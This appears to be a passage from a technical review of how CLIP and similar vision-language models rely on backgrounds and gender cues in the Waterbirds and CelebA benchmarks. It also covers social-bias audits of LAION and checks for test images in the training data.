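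With the true masks, the error rate in the worst group falls from 16.4% to 3.3%, a drop of about four-fifths. The background may not have caused all of those errors, because cropping also makes the bird larger and easier to recognise. A test with AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP with an extra input that marks the object, avoids this problem by leaving the image uncropped and the background in place. Marking the bird raised worst-group accuracy from 79.8% to 89.1% when the true label guided the choice of mask, and to 84.7% when it did not. Accuracy therefore improves even without cropping, but by less.

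A cleaner experiment would keep the bird at the same size and change only what is behind it. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of how image classifiers use visual cues, describes how to build such pairs from Waterbirds. Let $F_i$ be the bird, $A_i$ the mask that marks its pixels and $B_j$ a background of the opposite type from the same data split. The new image is

$$x_i' = A_i F_i + (1 - A_i) B_j$$

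If the lake behind a gull is replaced with a forest, the difference between CLIP's scores for the two images measures the effect of changing the background. The standard test set shows each bird on only one background, so it only allows comparisons between different birds.

### Removing the background from the embedding

Another approach edits CLIP's embedding of an image instead of the image itself. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) broke ViT-B/32's embeddings of Waterbirds images into 50 "concepts", directions in the embedding space that they chose so that each image depends strongly on only a few. To interpret each concept, they compared it with sentences that name a type of bird and a type of background. They treated a concept as spurious if the sentences that matched it best shared a background but named different birds. They then rebuilt each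 embedding without the spurious concepts and classified it with the prompts "a landbird" and "a waterbird".

Rebuilding the embeddings without the background concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 38.1% to 60.7% and average accuracy from 84.8% to 89.6%. Rebuilding them from all 50 concepts raised worst-group accuracy only to 39.0%, so nearly all of the worst-group gain came from removing the background concepts rather than from compressing the embeddings.

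Zhao and colleagues list 4,795 Waterbirds images, the size of the training set, so they may not have used the test set. But the 38.1% score can't come from either of the training set's small groups, because no whole number of correct answers out of their 56 or 184 images rounds to 38.1%. A more important complication is that setting a concept to zero changes the average embedding, which can move the threshold between the two classes. Part of the 22.6 points may therefore be due to a better threshold.

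*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) describes a similar experiment that largely avoids this second complication. It identifies the ten components of each model that are most associated with location and not with birds, then replaces each component's output with its average over the Waterbirds images. This removes the differences between backgrounds but leaves the average embedding roughly unchanged, so the threshold should hardly move. Worst-group accuracy still increased significantly in every model tested, and average accuracy also increased.

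These experiments work because CLIP represents the object and its background partly as separate quantities that add together. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* measures this with 300,000 pictures of everyday objects pasted onto random scenes. For each picture, it adds the embedding of the object alone to the embedding of the scene alone, then compares the sum with the embedding of the whole picture. The cosine similarity averages 0.82 for CLIP's ViT-B/16 and 0.72 for a similar network trained with ImageNet labels. This comparison may exaggerate the difference because, as the paper notes, natural images occupy a narrow cone in CLIP's embedding space, which gives even unrelated images somewhat similar embeddings.

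The paper then trains CLIP to ignore backgrounds. It pastes each bird onto many random scenes, averages the embeddings, and trains the image encoder to produce that average whatever the background. This raises zero-shot worst-group accuracy from 51.3% to 72.1% for a CLIP model trained on LAION, and from 50.9% to 59.1% for SigLIP 2, a later model that also matches images with text.

The training images come from the same two collections as Waterbirds, so some of this gain could be due to training on pasted birds. But that wouldn't explain why worst-group accuracy also rose by more than 10 points on two pairs of bird species in CounterAnimal, which consists of real photographs.

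### Models that can be told what a waterbird is

Hosseini and colleagues ran Waterbirds on three language models that accept images. They could avoid one of CLIP's difficulties by explaining the category in the prompt, which listed the birds that count as waterbirds, from albatrosses to the Pacific loon, and asked whether the picture showed one.

The table gives the accuracies that Hosseini and colleagues report. The last column estimates, in standard deviations, how far a water background shifts the models toward answering "yes". The estimate uses the same normal model as the previous section.

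| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land | Shift caused by background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94.6% | 81.4% | 64.0% | 96.0% | 1.05 |
| LLaVA | 59.3% | 13.2% | 77.4% | 99.8% | 1.71 |
| Llama | 94.3% | 79.9% | 39.0% | 70.9% | 0.79 |

All three models are more accurate when the background matches the bird. The shifts are of the same order as the 0.86 estimated earlier for OpenAI's CLIP, although the figure for LLaVA is uncertain because it made only about five errors on landbirds on land. Explaining the word "waterbird" removed neither this effect nor the threshold problem. LLaVA answers "no" too often and misses most waterbirds on land, while Llama answers "yes" too often and misclassifies most landbirds on water as waterbirds. Llama's worst-group accuracy is much lower than Qwen's (39.0% against 64.0%), even though the background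 shifts Llama's answers less.

Hosseini and colleagues see these gaps as a clear sign of remaining spurious correlations. But they point out that the models may make mistakes because the pictures look artificial, and that the results may be weak evidence about real photographs.

### Pasted birds, wrong labels and rare words

Poor image quality by itself wouldn't explain why accuracy is higher for waterbirds on water and for landbirds on land. A gull cut out and pasted into a bamboo forest may have the wrong lighting or rough edges, or may float in the air, and any of these could make it harder to recognise. But every bird in Waterbirds is a cut-out, including those on matching backgrounds, so these flaws would lower accuracy in all four groups.

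A more specific version of the objection could explain it. Forests are visually busy, so a pasted bird may be harder to see there than on open water. If CLIP tends to label hard-to-see birds as landbirds, it will get more landbirds right and more waterbirds wrong in forests. The results would look like a shortcut even if CLIP did not use the forest as evidence of a landbird. OCCAM can't rule this out, because cutting out the bird also makes it easier to see. The embedding experiments are better evidence, because deleting background information from an embedding improved accuracy even though it can't make a hidden bird visible.

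Some backgrounds also contain birds. If a sparrow is pasted over a lake with real gulls on it, "waterbird" is a reasonable answer, but the benchmark counts it as wrong. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* rebuilds Waterbirds without such backgrounds. Its improvements in worst-group accuracy were measured on this cleaned version, so stray birds can't be the only cause of the worst-group errors.

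Some of the pasted birds may also be mislabeled. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) includes a table that marks the CUB species as land or water birds, and it lists the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as water birds. All three live on land, and none belongs to the families that Sagawa and colleagues define as waterbirds. A program that searched the species names for "tern" would have picked up all three by mistake, because "Eastern" and "Western" contain those letters.

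If Waterbirds itself contains these errors, they would affect about 7% of the test images labelled as waterbirds. The test set has about 29 images per species, so the three species would account for roughly 87 of those 1,284 images. A model that correctly called them landbirds would lose about 7 percentage points of accuracy in both waterbird groups. The language models that Hosseini and colleagues tested would be marked wrong for following the definition in the prompt. But the three species appear on both backgrounds, so the errors would mainly lower accuracy overall and do little to create a gap between water and land backgrounds.

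The class names are another problem for CLIP. People who post a picture of a mallard are likely to write "mallard" or "duck" rather than "waterbird", and few people outside ornithology use the word "landbird". CLIP may therefore have seen too few captions with these words to learn the boundary between the two classes. But the class names can't explain OCCAM's results, because its prompts already used species names and worst-group accuracy still rose by 13 points when the background was removed.

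### Validity criteria for trained classifiers

Even if CLIP uses the backgrounds, Waterbirds might not be a good way to compare models. Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for judging benchmarks of this kind. The first, described earlier, is that a conventionally trained model does much worse on some groups than on others. The second is that different methods for reducing reliance on spurious features should get different scores. The third is that the benchmark should rank these methods much as other benchmarks that pose a similar difficulty do.

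To apply the third criterion, they needed a measure of how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They trained one model in the standard way and another that gives more weight to images from small groups, then compared how well the two predict the labels of the worst test group:

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{standard model})}$$

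A high $K$ means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds in Waterbirds with solid grey, $K$ fell, as it should. The third criterion, which they call convergent validity, measures how quickly a benchmark's agreement with the other benchmarks declines as the difference between their values of $K$ grows, and a higher score is better.

| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
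|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. ImageNetBG fails all three criteria, and MultiNLI fails the third. Bell and colleagues accept the others and an eighth benchmark, NICO++, with a $K$ of −0.47 and a spread across groups of 11.14. The cut-off is a matter of judgement, since MetaShift passes the second criterion with a spread only slightly larger than ImageNetBG's. Benchmarks that pass can still rank training methods very differently. In published results, the best of 22 methods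 on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++.

Waterbirds and Citybirds tie for the highest convergent validity. Bell and colleagues made Citybirds by replacing the water and land backgrounds in Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes. The two benchmarks use the same birds and have the same $K$, so they are almost bound to agree. That agreement raises both scores, which are therefore probably too high.

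These results for trained models don't carry over directly to zero-shot CLIP, but the criteria could be adapted. Zero-shot CLIP easily meets the first, though a badly placed threshold can also produce large differences between groups. It also meets the second if the comparison is between CLIP models rather than training methods, but changing the prompts can move a single model's score by more than 70 points. The third would be the most useful. If Waterbirds measures a shortcut that CLIP learned from the web, it should rank CLIP models in roughly the same order as a test of backgrounds in real photographs does, when both use the same style of prompt.

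Citybirds could also serve as a control for CLIP. It is as hard as Waterbirds for a trained classifier, because the training set creates the correlation between bird and background whichever scenes it uses. On the web, waterbirds are surely linked much more closely to water than to cities or countryside. If CLIP's errors on Waterbirds come from that link, the gap between backgrounds should shrink considerably on Citybirds, but if they come mainly from the pasted birds, the gap should stay about the same.

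## Does the CelebA hair-colour test reflect the social associations CLIP learned?

A CelebA score is very limited evidence of the social associations CLIP learned. The test covers hair colour in photographs of celebrities, whereas audits of CLIP and its training data cover how gender and race are linked to jobs, character and crime. Even as a measure of gender bias about hair colour, the score is hard to interpret, because CLIP often does worst on a group other than blond men and people disagree about who is blond.

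### Are blond men the worst group?

Blond men are the hard group for networks trained on CelebA because they make up less than 1% of the training images. Zhang and Ré found that CLIP's ResNet-50 had a zero-shot worst-group accuracy of 74.0%. When they trained a linear classifier on the same image embeddings, using CelebA's training set, worst-group accuracy fell to 11.9%, although average accuracy rose from 81.9% to 94.7%. The classifier evidently learned most of its shortcut from CelebA.

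Papers disagree about whether zero-shot CLIP is also least accurate on blond men. Yang and colleagues left CelebA out of their results because CLIP's accuracy "does not degrade" for this group, but they give no figures. Sarridis and colleagues write that blond men typically have the lowest score, but for each of their 194 models they report only the lowest score, not the group it came from.

The group sizes can often show which group a score comes from. The test set has 180 blond men, so their accuracy must be a whole number divided by 180. For example, 133 correct answers give 73.9% and 134 give 74.4%, so Zhang and Ré's 74.0% must come from another group. The table applies this check to OpenAI's encoders. One of the table's sources is *PerceptionCLIP* (2023), a method that adds details such as gender and age to the prompts. All the scores are baselines without debiasing.

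| Encoder | Source | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Could the worst group be blond men? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Zhang and Ré | 74.0% | 81.9% | No |
| ResNet-50 | *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* | 69.69% | 81.58% | No |
| ResNet-50 | *PerceptionCLIP* | 73.87% | 81.05% | No |
| ViT-B/32 | *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* | 78.89% | 84.27% | Yes (142 of 180) |
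| ViT-B/32 | *PerceptionCLIP* | 75.82% | 80.73% | No |
| ViT-B/16 | *PerceptionCLIP* | 62.01% | 75.16% | No |
| ViT-L/14 | *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* | 73.35% | 81.20% | No |
| ViT-L/14 | *PerceptionCLIP* | 77.36% | 86.98% | Only on training images |
| ViT-L/14 | *SegDebias* | 72.8% | 87.6% | Yes (131 of 180) |

The check assumes that the papers used the standard test set. *PerceptionCLIP* may not have, because several of its Waterbirds scores match whole numbers of images in the small groups of that dataset's training set (16.07%, for example, is 9 out of 56). If it also used CelebA's training images, its ViT-L/14 score could be 1,073 out of 1,387 blond men, but its other three scores still couldn't come from that group.

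A match doesn't prove that blond men were the worst group, since another group could have the same accuracy by chance. There is further evidence for the *SegDebias* score, because non-blond women make up 49% of the test images. If they had scored 72.8%, the average would have been below 87% even with every other image correct. (The paper gives 49% as the share of blond women, but their share is 12%.) Blond men are the most likely worst group in that test.

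Sarridis and colleagues list individual worst-group scores for 11 of their best models. Seven of these scores, such as 89.2% and 87.0%, don't match any whole number of correct answers on the 180 blond men, so another group did worst in those models. Blond men may be the worst group more often among the weaker models, but they clearly aren't in general.

### Too many people called blond

The averages suggest instead that the threshold between the two answers is in the wrong place, as it often is on Waterbirds. About 87% of the people in the test set are not blond. In Zhang and Ré's test, no group scored below 74.0% and the average was 81.9%, so CLIP must have called at least one in six non-blond people blond. If CLIP also associates blond hair with women, it will make this mistake most often with non-blond women.

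The prompts probably contribute to the problem. *SegDebias* and *PerceptionCLIP* both ask CLIP to choose between a celebrity with "blond hair" and one with "dark hair", but CelebA's second class is everyone who isn't blond, including people with grey hair, red hair or no hair. A man with white hair fits neither prompt well. Sarridis and colleagues avoid this by writing prompts for grey, red, auburn and bald as well as dark, black and brown.

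In *PerceptionCLIP*, mentioning gender in the prompts raised worst-group accuracy from 73.9% to 80.4% for ResNet-50 but lowered it from 77.4% to 74.3% for ViT-L/14. Average accuracy for ViT-L/14 also fell, from 87.0% to 80.3%. There are too few blond people for errors on them alone to explain that drop, so the new prompts must have led CLIP to call more non-blond people blond.

Hosseini and colleagues report accuracy for all four groups, but they tested the language model Qwen2-VL rather than CLIP. They asked Qwen2-VL whether the person in each picture had blond hair.

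| Hair | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| Not blond | 81.7% | 74.8% |

The worst group is non-blond women, the largest group in the test set. Hosseini and colleagues consider the gaps between men and women "not particularly meaningful", because trained classifiers often score below 50% on blond men, while Qwen2-VL scores over 96%. But Qwen2-VL scores that high partly because it readily answers "yes". Under the normal model used for Waterbirds, its answers shift toward "blond" by about 0.26 standard deviations when the person in the photo is a woman, roughly a quarter of the effect of a water background on its answers about birds. With the best threshold, blond men and non-blond women would both score about 89%.

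Even this small shift may not come from a shortcut. Non-blond women in CelebA may have lighter hair than non-blond men, for example because more of them have highlights. A model that used only hair would then make more mistakes on the women. Researchers can't swap the cue as they can in Waterbirds, because CelebA has no photographs of the same hair on a man and a woman.

CLIP could use gender if it helped. *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models* (2023) reports that CLIP predicts CelebA's sex label with 98% accuracy. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) breaks CLIP's embeddings down into separate concepts and finds that the one for blond people is significantly associated with the predictions of a gender classifier built on CLIP. So hair colour and gender are connected in the embeddings, but this experiment looks at predictions of gender,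 while the CelebA test looks at whether gender affects predictions of hair colour.

*SegDebias* offers more direct evidence. It found the smallest set of image patches that received half of CLIP's attention, then divided the area these patches shared with the hair by the total area that the patches and hair covered. This overlap was 52.9%, compared with 70.0% for the bird in Waterbirds. CLIP therefore attends to much of the picture besides the hair. However, the image encoder computes this attention without seeing the prompts, so it doesn't show which parts of the picture affect the answer about hair colour.

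### Who counts as blond?

CelebA came with almost no information about how its labels were made, except that a professional labelling company produced them. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022), two people independently labelled the same 1,000 images for all 40 attributes. They disagreed about blond hair on 101 images, compared with 23 for gender and 3 for eyeglasses.

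Disagreement on 10% of the images is large given that only about 15% of the people in CelebA are labelled blond. If each annotator also called 15% of the faces blond, they agreed on only about 100 of the 150 faces each called blond in every 1,000 images. Either annotator would therefore score about 67% on blond people when marked against the other's labels. Most of CLIP's zero-shot scores are higher than that. However, the annotators saw cropped faces, which may have hidden some of the hair.

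Wu and colleagues also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in CelebA, in which both images are the same photograph with changes such as different brightness. The two copies had conflicting blond labels in 112 pairs and conflicting gender labels in 12. They estimated error rates for the 12 attributes on which their annotators agreed at least 95% of the time. Blond hair didn't meet that threshold, so they gave no error rate for it.

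A few labelling errors can greatly affect the measured accuracy for a group as small as blond men. Suppose that 38 of the 180 men labelled blond in the test set were actually non-blond, a number equal to about 0.5% of the 7,535 men labelled non-blond. A model that judged every hair colour correctly would then score only 79% on the blond group. Mislabelling 38 blond men as non-blond would have almost no visible effect, because it would change the larger group's accuracy by at most half a point.

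Errors in the gender label could have the opposite effect. Wu and colleagues judged 4.2% of the "male" labels they checked to be wrong. If that rate holds in the test set and the women mislabelled as men are blond as often as other women, about 66 of the 180 "blond men" are women. If CLIP associates blond hair with women, it would classify these women's hair colour correctly more often than the men's, and the score would understate the bias. But if the 12 conflicting pairs reflect the real error rate, only about 4 of the 180 would be women.

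Errors are common in CelebA's other labels too. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) estimates that about 15% of the images, or some 30,000, are mislabelled, often because the tag for having no beard is missing. That figure can't be applied to hair colour, but it is a reason to check the 180 blond men by hand, which would take one person less than a day.

### What audits find about people in LAION

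Mislabelling hair colour is fairly harmless, and researchers who study social bias in CLIP have mostly looked at more damaging labels. Agarwal and colleagues found in 2021 that CLIP sometimes classified pictures of men into crime-related categories, as Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) recount in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. In 2024, Birhane and colleagues found that training on a larger web dataset could worsen such stereotypes, including the labelling of Black and Latino men as criminals.

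Girrbach and colleagues looked for the origin of these associations in the training data. Earlier audits had covered only the captions or small subsets of the images. They annotated nearly all of LAION-400M, apart from the 9% of images that were no longer online:

1. A detector located the people in each image. After dropping those too small to judge, the researchers had about 200 million people in 108 million images.
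2. Three language models that accept images labelled samples of these people by perceived gender and by perceived race or ethnicity.
3. The researchers kept mainly the examples on which all three models agreed, and used them to train two classifiers.
4. The classifiers labelled everyone else.

The gender classifier agreed with 97.2% of the labels held back for testing. Agreement on race was lower, at 87.4%. But when two people labelled 648 images, they agreed with each other on race (a kappa of 0.654, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) only slightly more than they agreed with the classifier (0.638).

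About 42% of the people were labelled as men, 35% as women, and most of the rest as unclear. To study crime, the researchers collected images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, then compared each group's share of these images with its share of the whole dataset. Men's share was 57% higher in the crime-related images. The share of people perceived as Black was 51% higher, and that of people perceived as Middle Eastern was 206% higher, or about three times as large. The shares of people perceived as White and East Asian were both 22% lower.

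These figures show which people appear near crime words, but not how the captions describe them. A caption with the word "murder" may describe a suspect, a victim, a detective or an actor. CLIP's training doesn't necessarily distinguish these roles, so a news photograph of a victim's family could strengthen the association between their appearance and crime. Among captions that weren't neutral in tone, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% for women and 40% for Middle Eastern people.

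The most useful part of the study connects the data to the model. For each of 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", the researchers took the images whose captions contained the word and which showed only men or only women. The share showing women is the dataset's bias for that word. They measured CLIP's bias as

$$d(c) = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in F} \cos(x, c) - \text{mean}_{y \in M} \cos(y, c)}{\text{stddev}_{w \in F \cup M} \cos(w, c)}$$

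where $c$ is the word, $F$ is a set of pictures of women and $M$ is a set of pictures of men. A positive value means that CLIP places the word closer to women.

The two measures were strongly correlated. In a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, a linear fit to the dataset's bias explained 57% to 71% of the variation in the model's bias, depending on which pictures of men and women the researchers used. They found similar results in 12 CLIP models. The relationship was weaker for a second list of words that included more general terms. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions combined the words with people who weren't White.

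This is good evidence that CLIP learns many of its gender associations from which words accompany images of men and women. It isn't proof, because the researchers didn't retrain CLIP on data with different proportions. The gender classifier could also inflate the correlation if it shares some of CLIP's associations and labels the dataset accordingly. It was built from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, and sometimes used clothing to label a person's gender when most of the person was hidden.

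### The same embeddings, different words

The hair-colour test and the audit both compare CLIP's embeddings of men and women, but they do so with different text. Let $m_F$ and $m_M$ be the average embeddings of women and men. The audit measures

$$(m_F - m_M) \cdot t_c$$

before dividing by the spread, where $t_c$ is the embedding of a word such as "sailor". For women and men with the same colour of hair, the effect of gender on the CelebA answer is

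$$(m_F - m_M) \cdot (t_{\text{blond}} - t_{\text{dark}})$$

A model with no gender bias about hair colour could still have strong gender biases about jobs and crime. The difference it learned between women and men could be nearly unrelated to the contrast between "blond" and "dark" but closely related to "nurse" or "criminal".

A CLIP model can score well on CelebA even when its gender bias correlates strongly with that of its training captions. In the tests by Sarridis and colleagues, ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M had a worst-group accuracy of 81.9% on CelebA, compared with 75.8% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32. Girrbach and colleagues also used ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M for their main comparison, and found correlations of 0.75 to 0.84 between the gender bias of the captions and that of the model.

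Worst-group accuracy can only be computed when there are correct answers. The hair-colour test has them because hair colour is visible, though some cases are doubtful. A portrait doesn't show whether a person is a criminal, so auditors have to measure whether CLIP applies the word "criminal" more readily to some people than to others.

A high CelebA score therefore shows that, with the prompts used, CLIP's answers match the hair labels fairly well for both men and women in celebrity photographs. Gender may still influence those answers, and the score can't reveal racial bias because the test's groups ignore race. Researchers could make the test more informative about web data by applying the method of Girrbach and colleagues to the word "blond". They would count how often LAION captions containing the word are paired with images of women, then check whether CLIP models trained on data with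 a stronger association are also more likely to call non-blond women blond.

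## Were the test images already in CLIP's training data?

Some of the photographs used to make Waterbirds and CelebA were probably in CLIP's training data, but there appears to be no published count. OpenAI checked 35 other datasets and found that copies in the training data raised accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. Such copies would also tend to raise worst-group accuracy, so they could partly hide a shortcut but are unlikely to cause low scores.

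### Where the photographs came from

*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) notes that CUB's bird photographs came from Flickr. For that paper, researchers collected more Flickr photographs of the same 200 species and screened them for copies of CUB's images. The scenes in Places came from image search engines, and CelebA's celebrity photographs came from the web.

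A later web crawl could pick up the same photographs, at their original addresses or on other sites that reused them. LAION-5B draws on web pages collected up to September 2022, about eleven years after CUB appeared. OpenAI's data is linked to Flickr even more directly because, according to Radford and colleagues, it includes part of YFCC100M, a large collection of Flickr photographs and videos.

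The Waterbirds composites themselves are unlikely to appear on ordinary web pages, although papers and blog posts may show a few as examples. The table lists the kinds of overlap that matter.

| Kind of overlap | Example | What CLIP could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The test picture of a gull in a bamboo forest | The answer for that picture, if the caption names the bird |
| Near copy | The same picture, cropped or compressed | Much the same |
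| Copy of a part | The gull's original photograph by the sea, or the empty forest | What this gull looks like, but also that gulls go with the sea |
| Same kind of picture | Other gulls on land, or other cut-outs pasted onto scenes | How to handle such pictures in general |

Pictures in the last row are not contamination, because CLIP could learn from them without having seen any test image. LAION's CLIP-based filter is more likely to keep a copy of a test image if its caption is "herring gull" than if its caption is a file name, so the copies that remain are the ones most likely to help CLIP on the test.

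### How to look for copies

The only published comparison of these benchmarks with web data seems to be in an appendix to *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* by Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023). They used a CLIP image encoder to find the LAION-400M picture most similar to each test image. On Waterbirds, CLIP classified birds more accurately when the nearest LAION picture was more similar. They found the same pattern on CelebA, but there they tested predictions of gender, not hair colour.

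The plot shows similarities but doesn't count copies. Similarity and accuracy would rise together even if LAION contained no photograph from CUB or Places, because a gull on a lake resembles more web photographs than a gull in a bamboo forest does, and CLIP is also better at classifying the gull on the lake.

A proper audit of Waterbirds would search for the parts as well as the composites:

1. Collect the 5,794 composites in the test set, the CUB photographs their birds came from and the Places photographs behind them.
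2. Search the training data for close matches to each, using a model built to detect copies.
3. Check the matches by eye.
4. Read the captions of the confirmed copies and note whether they name the bird.
5. Report the share of copies in each of the four groups, and CLIP's accuracy with and without them.

The choice of detector in step 2 matters a lot. *DataComp* (2023) compares a specialised copy detector with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 on a public test of edited images. When each detector's threshold was set so that 90% of the pairs it flagged were real copies, the specialised detector found 80% of all copies and CLIP found 2%. The test includes heavily edited images, so CLIP would probably do better on ordinary resized photographs.

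Step 3 is necessary because most matches can be false. In an audit of CLIP-style training data, *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) reports 1,195 candidate pairs, but manual inspection confirmed overlap for only 15 of 25,417 test images. Removing those 15 changed average retrieval accuracy by at most 0.02 points. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar problem with medical scans, where the flagged matches showed the same view of different patients. A detector could easily make the same mistake with two herring gulls photographed from the side.

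### What is left of LAION to search

The audit has become harder since December 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory reported links to suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. LAION withdrew the dataset and its known derivatives, then reissued it in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion image-text pairs (LAION, 2024). Its two versions leave out about 1.1% and 3.0% of the original pairs, so either would cover nearly all the data that earlier CLIP models could have used.

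Researchers have to state their affiliation and accept conditions to get access. The English part of the smaller version holds links and captions for 2.1 billion images in 467 gigabytes of files. It does not include the images, and many links no longer work. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues could download only 377 million images from LAION-400M.

Ready-made search indices are less dependable. Before the withdrawal, LAION released an index of all of LAION-5B in *CLIP-Retrieval Update* (2023), and *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (2023) came with compact indices of the English part. Either may now be unavailable. The search program still exists, but according to Ecosyste.ms' *clip-retrieval*, users must supply the address of a search server. ClickHouse's *LAION 5B dataset* offers embeddings of 100 million images, less than 2% of the original.

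An auditor could check Waterbirds without an index by searching the Re-LAION captions for the 200 species names, downloading the matching images and running a copy detector on them. This would miss copies whose captions don't name the species, but those copies would also help CLIP the least.

DataComp's pool of 12.8 billion pairs is easier to search in one respect, because its metadata includes CLIP features for every image. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out that users have to download the images again, as with LAION. DataComp's makers removed near copies of their own evaluation images, but copies of images from other benchmarks may remain. Their download tool blurs faces by default, so a CelebA photograph in DataComp would usually show the hair but not a clear face.

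Outsiders can't search OpenAI's training data, and inferring contamination from a model's behaviour is unreliable. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) took language models that accept images, deliberately trained them on popular benchmarks, and then tried to detect the contamination. Existing methods failed or gave inconsistent results. Their own method, which tests models on altered versions of the benchmark images, worked better, but they didn't develop it for zero-shot CLIP.

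### How much copies help

Radford and colleagues, who could search CLIP's training data, checked 35 test datasets for overlap with it. For each dataset, they ran a duplicate detector, inspected the matches and chose a threshold for counting an image as a copy. Then they compared CLIP's accuracy on the full dataset with its accuracy on the images that had no detected copy.

They found no overlap in 9 datasets, and the median was 2.2%. Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs labelled by species, is the closest of those they discuss to CUB. It had an overlap of 12.1%, the second highest, and the largest gain in accuracy, 0.6 percentage points. If $c$ is the share of images with copies, the gain is

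$$a_{\text{all}} - a_{\text{clean}} = c\,(a_{\text{copied}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

where $a_{\text{all}}$, $a_{\text{copied}}$ and $a_{\text{clean}}$ are the accuracies on all images, those with copies and those without. For Birdsnap, CLIP was therefore about 5 points more accurate on the copied birds than on the others (0.6 divided by 0.121).

The highest overlap was 21.5%, for Country211, a benchmark for identifying where a photograph was taken. The overlap raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, or about 1 point on the copied images. Radford and colleagues suggest the gain was small because the captions often didn't mention the location. A copy seems to help mainly when its caption contains the answer.

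These estimates could be wrong because nobody can check how many copies the detector missed among 400 million images, and because the copied images may be easier or harder than the rest. In one video dataset, for example, CLIP's accuracy was about 20 points lower on the "copies", many of which were black frames.

Retraining avoids the second problem. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on about 200 million LAION images plus ImageNet. They then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to a test image than that test image's closest match in the ImageNet training set, and trained CLIP again. This left the test set about as different from CLIP's training data as it is from ImageNet's.

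They did this for several test sets that use ImageNet's classes. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions.

| Test set | Near copies in LAION-400M | LAION images removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,553 of 50,889 | 8.3 million | 50.2% | 44.8% |
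| ImageNet-R | 297 of 30,000 | 5.7 million | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ImageNet validation | 70 of 50,000 | 0.4 million | 68.7% | 68.6% |
| ObjectNet | 0 of 18,574 | 0.3 million | 44.0% | 43.7% |

The counts of near copies are probably too low, because their strict threshold for CLIP similarity misses many edited copies. But the deletions removed far more than copies, about 160 LAION images for every sketch, and accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch still fell by only 5.4 points. An ImageNet model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would score about 14% on the sketches, so close matches explain little of CLIP's advantage.

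This result is also a reason not to treat differences in the similarity plots for Waterbirds and CelebA as the effect of copies. The original LAION-trained model's accuracy ranged from 35% on sketches without a similar LAION picture to 69% on sketches with a copy, but the effect of copies was much smaller than that 34-point difference.

### Pictures of the same kind

The deletions left many other drawings in the data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) estimated that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, such as drawings, so they repeated the experiment, this time filtering images by style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers that sorted the rest of the data. This gave them 57 million images that were almost certainly photographs.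 They trained a new CLIP model on these and compared it with one trained on 57 million random LAION images.

| Training data | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on them but became slightly better at photographs. So CLIP's good results on drawings depend heavily on training on other drawings, even if the test drawings were not in its training data. The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, which suggests that it would also occur with larger ones.

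Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about ImageNet-C, a popular test that adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts to ImageNet photographs. These distortions were unfamiliar to models trained on the clean photographs, but the web is full of blurry and badly compressed pictures. Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with image patches like stickers.

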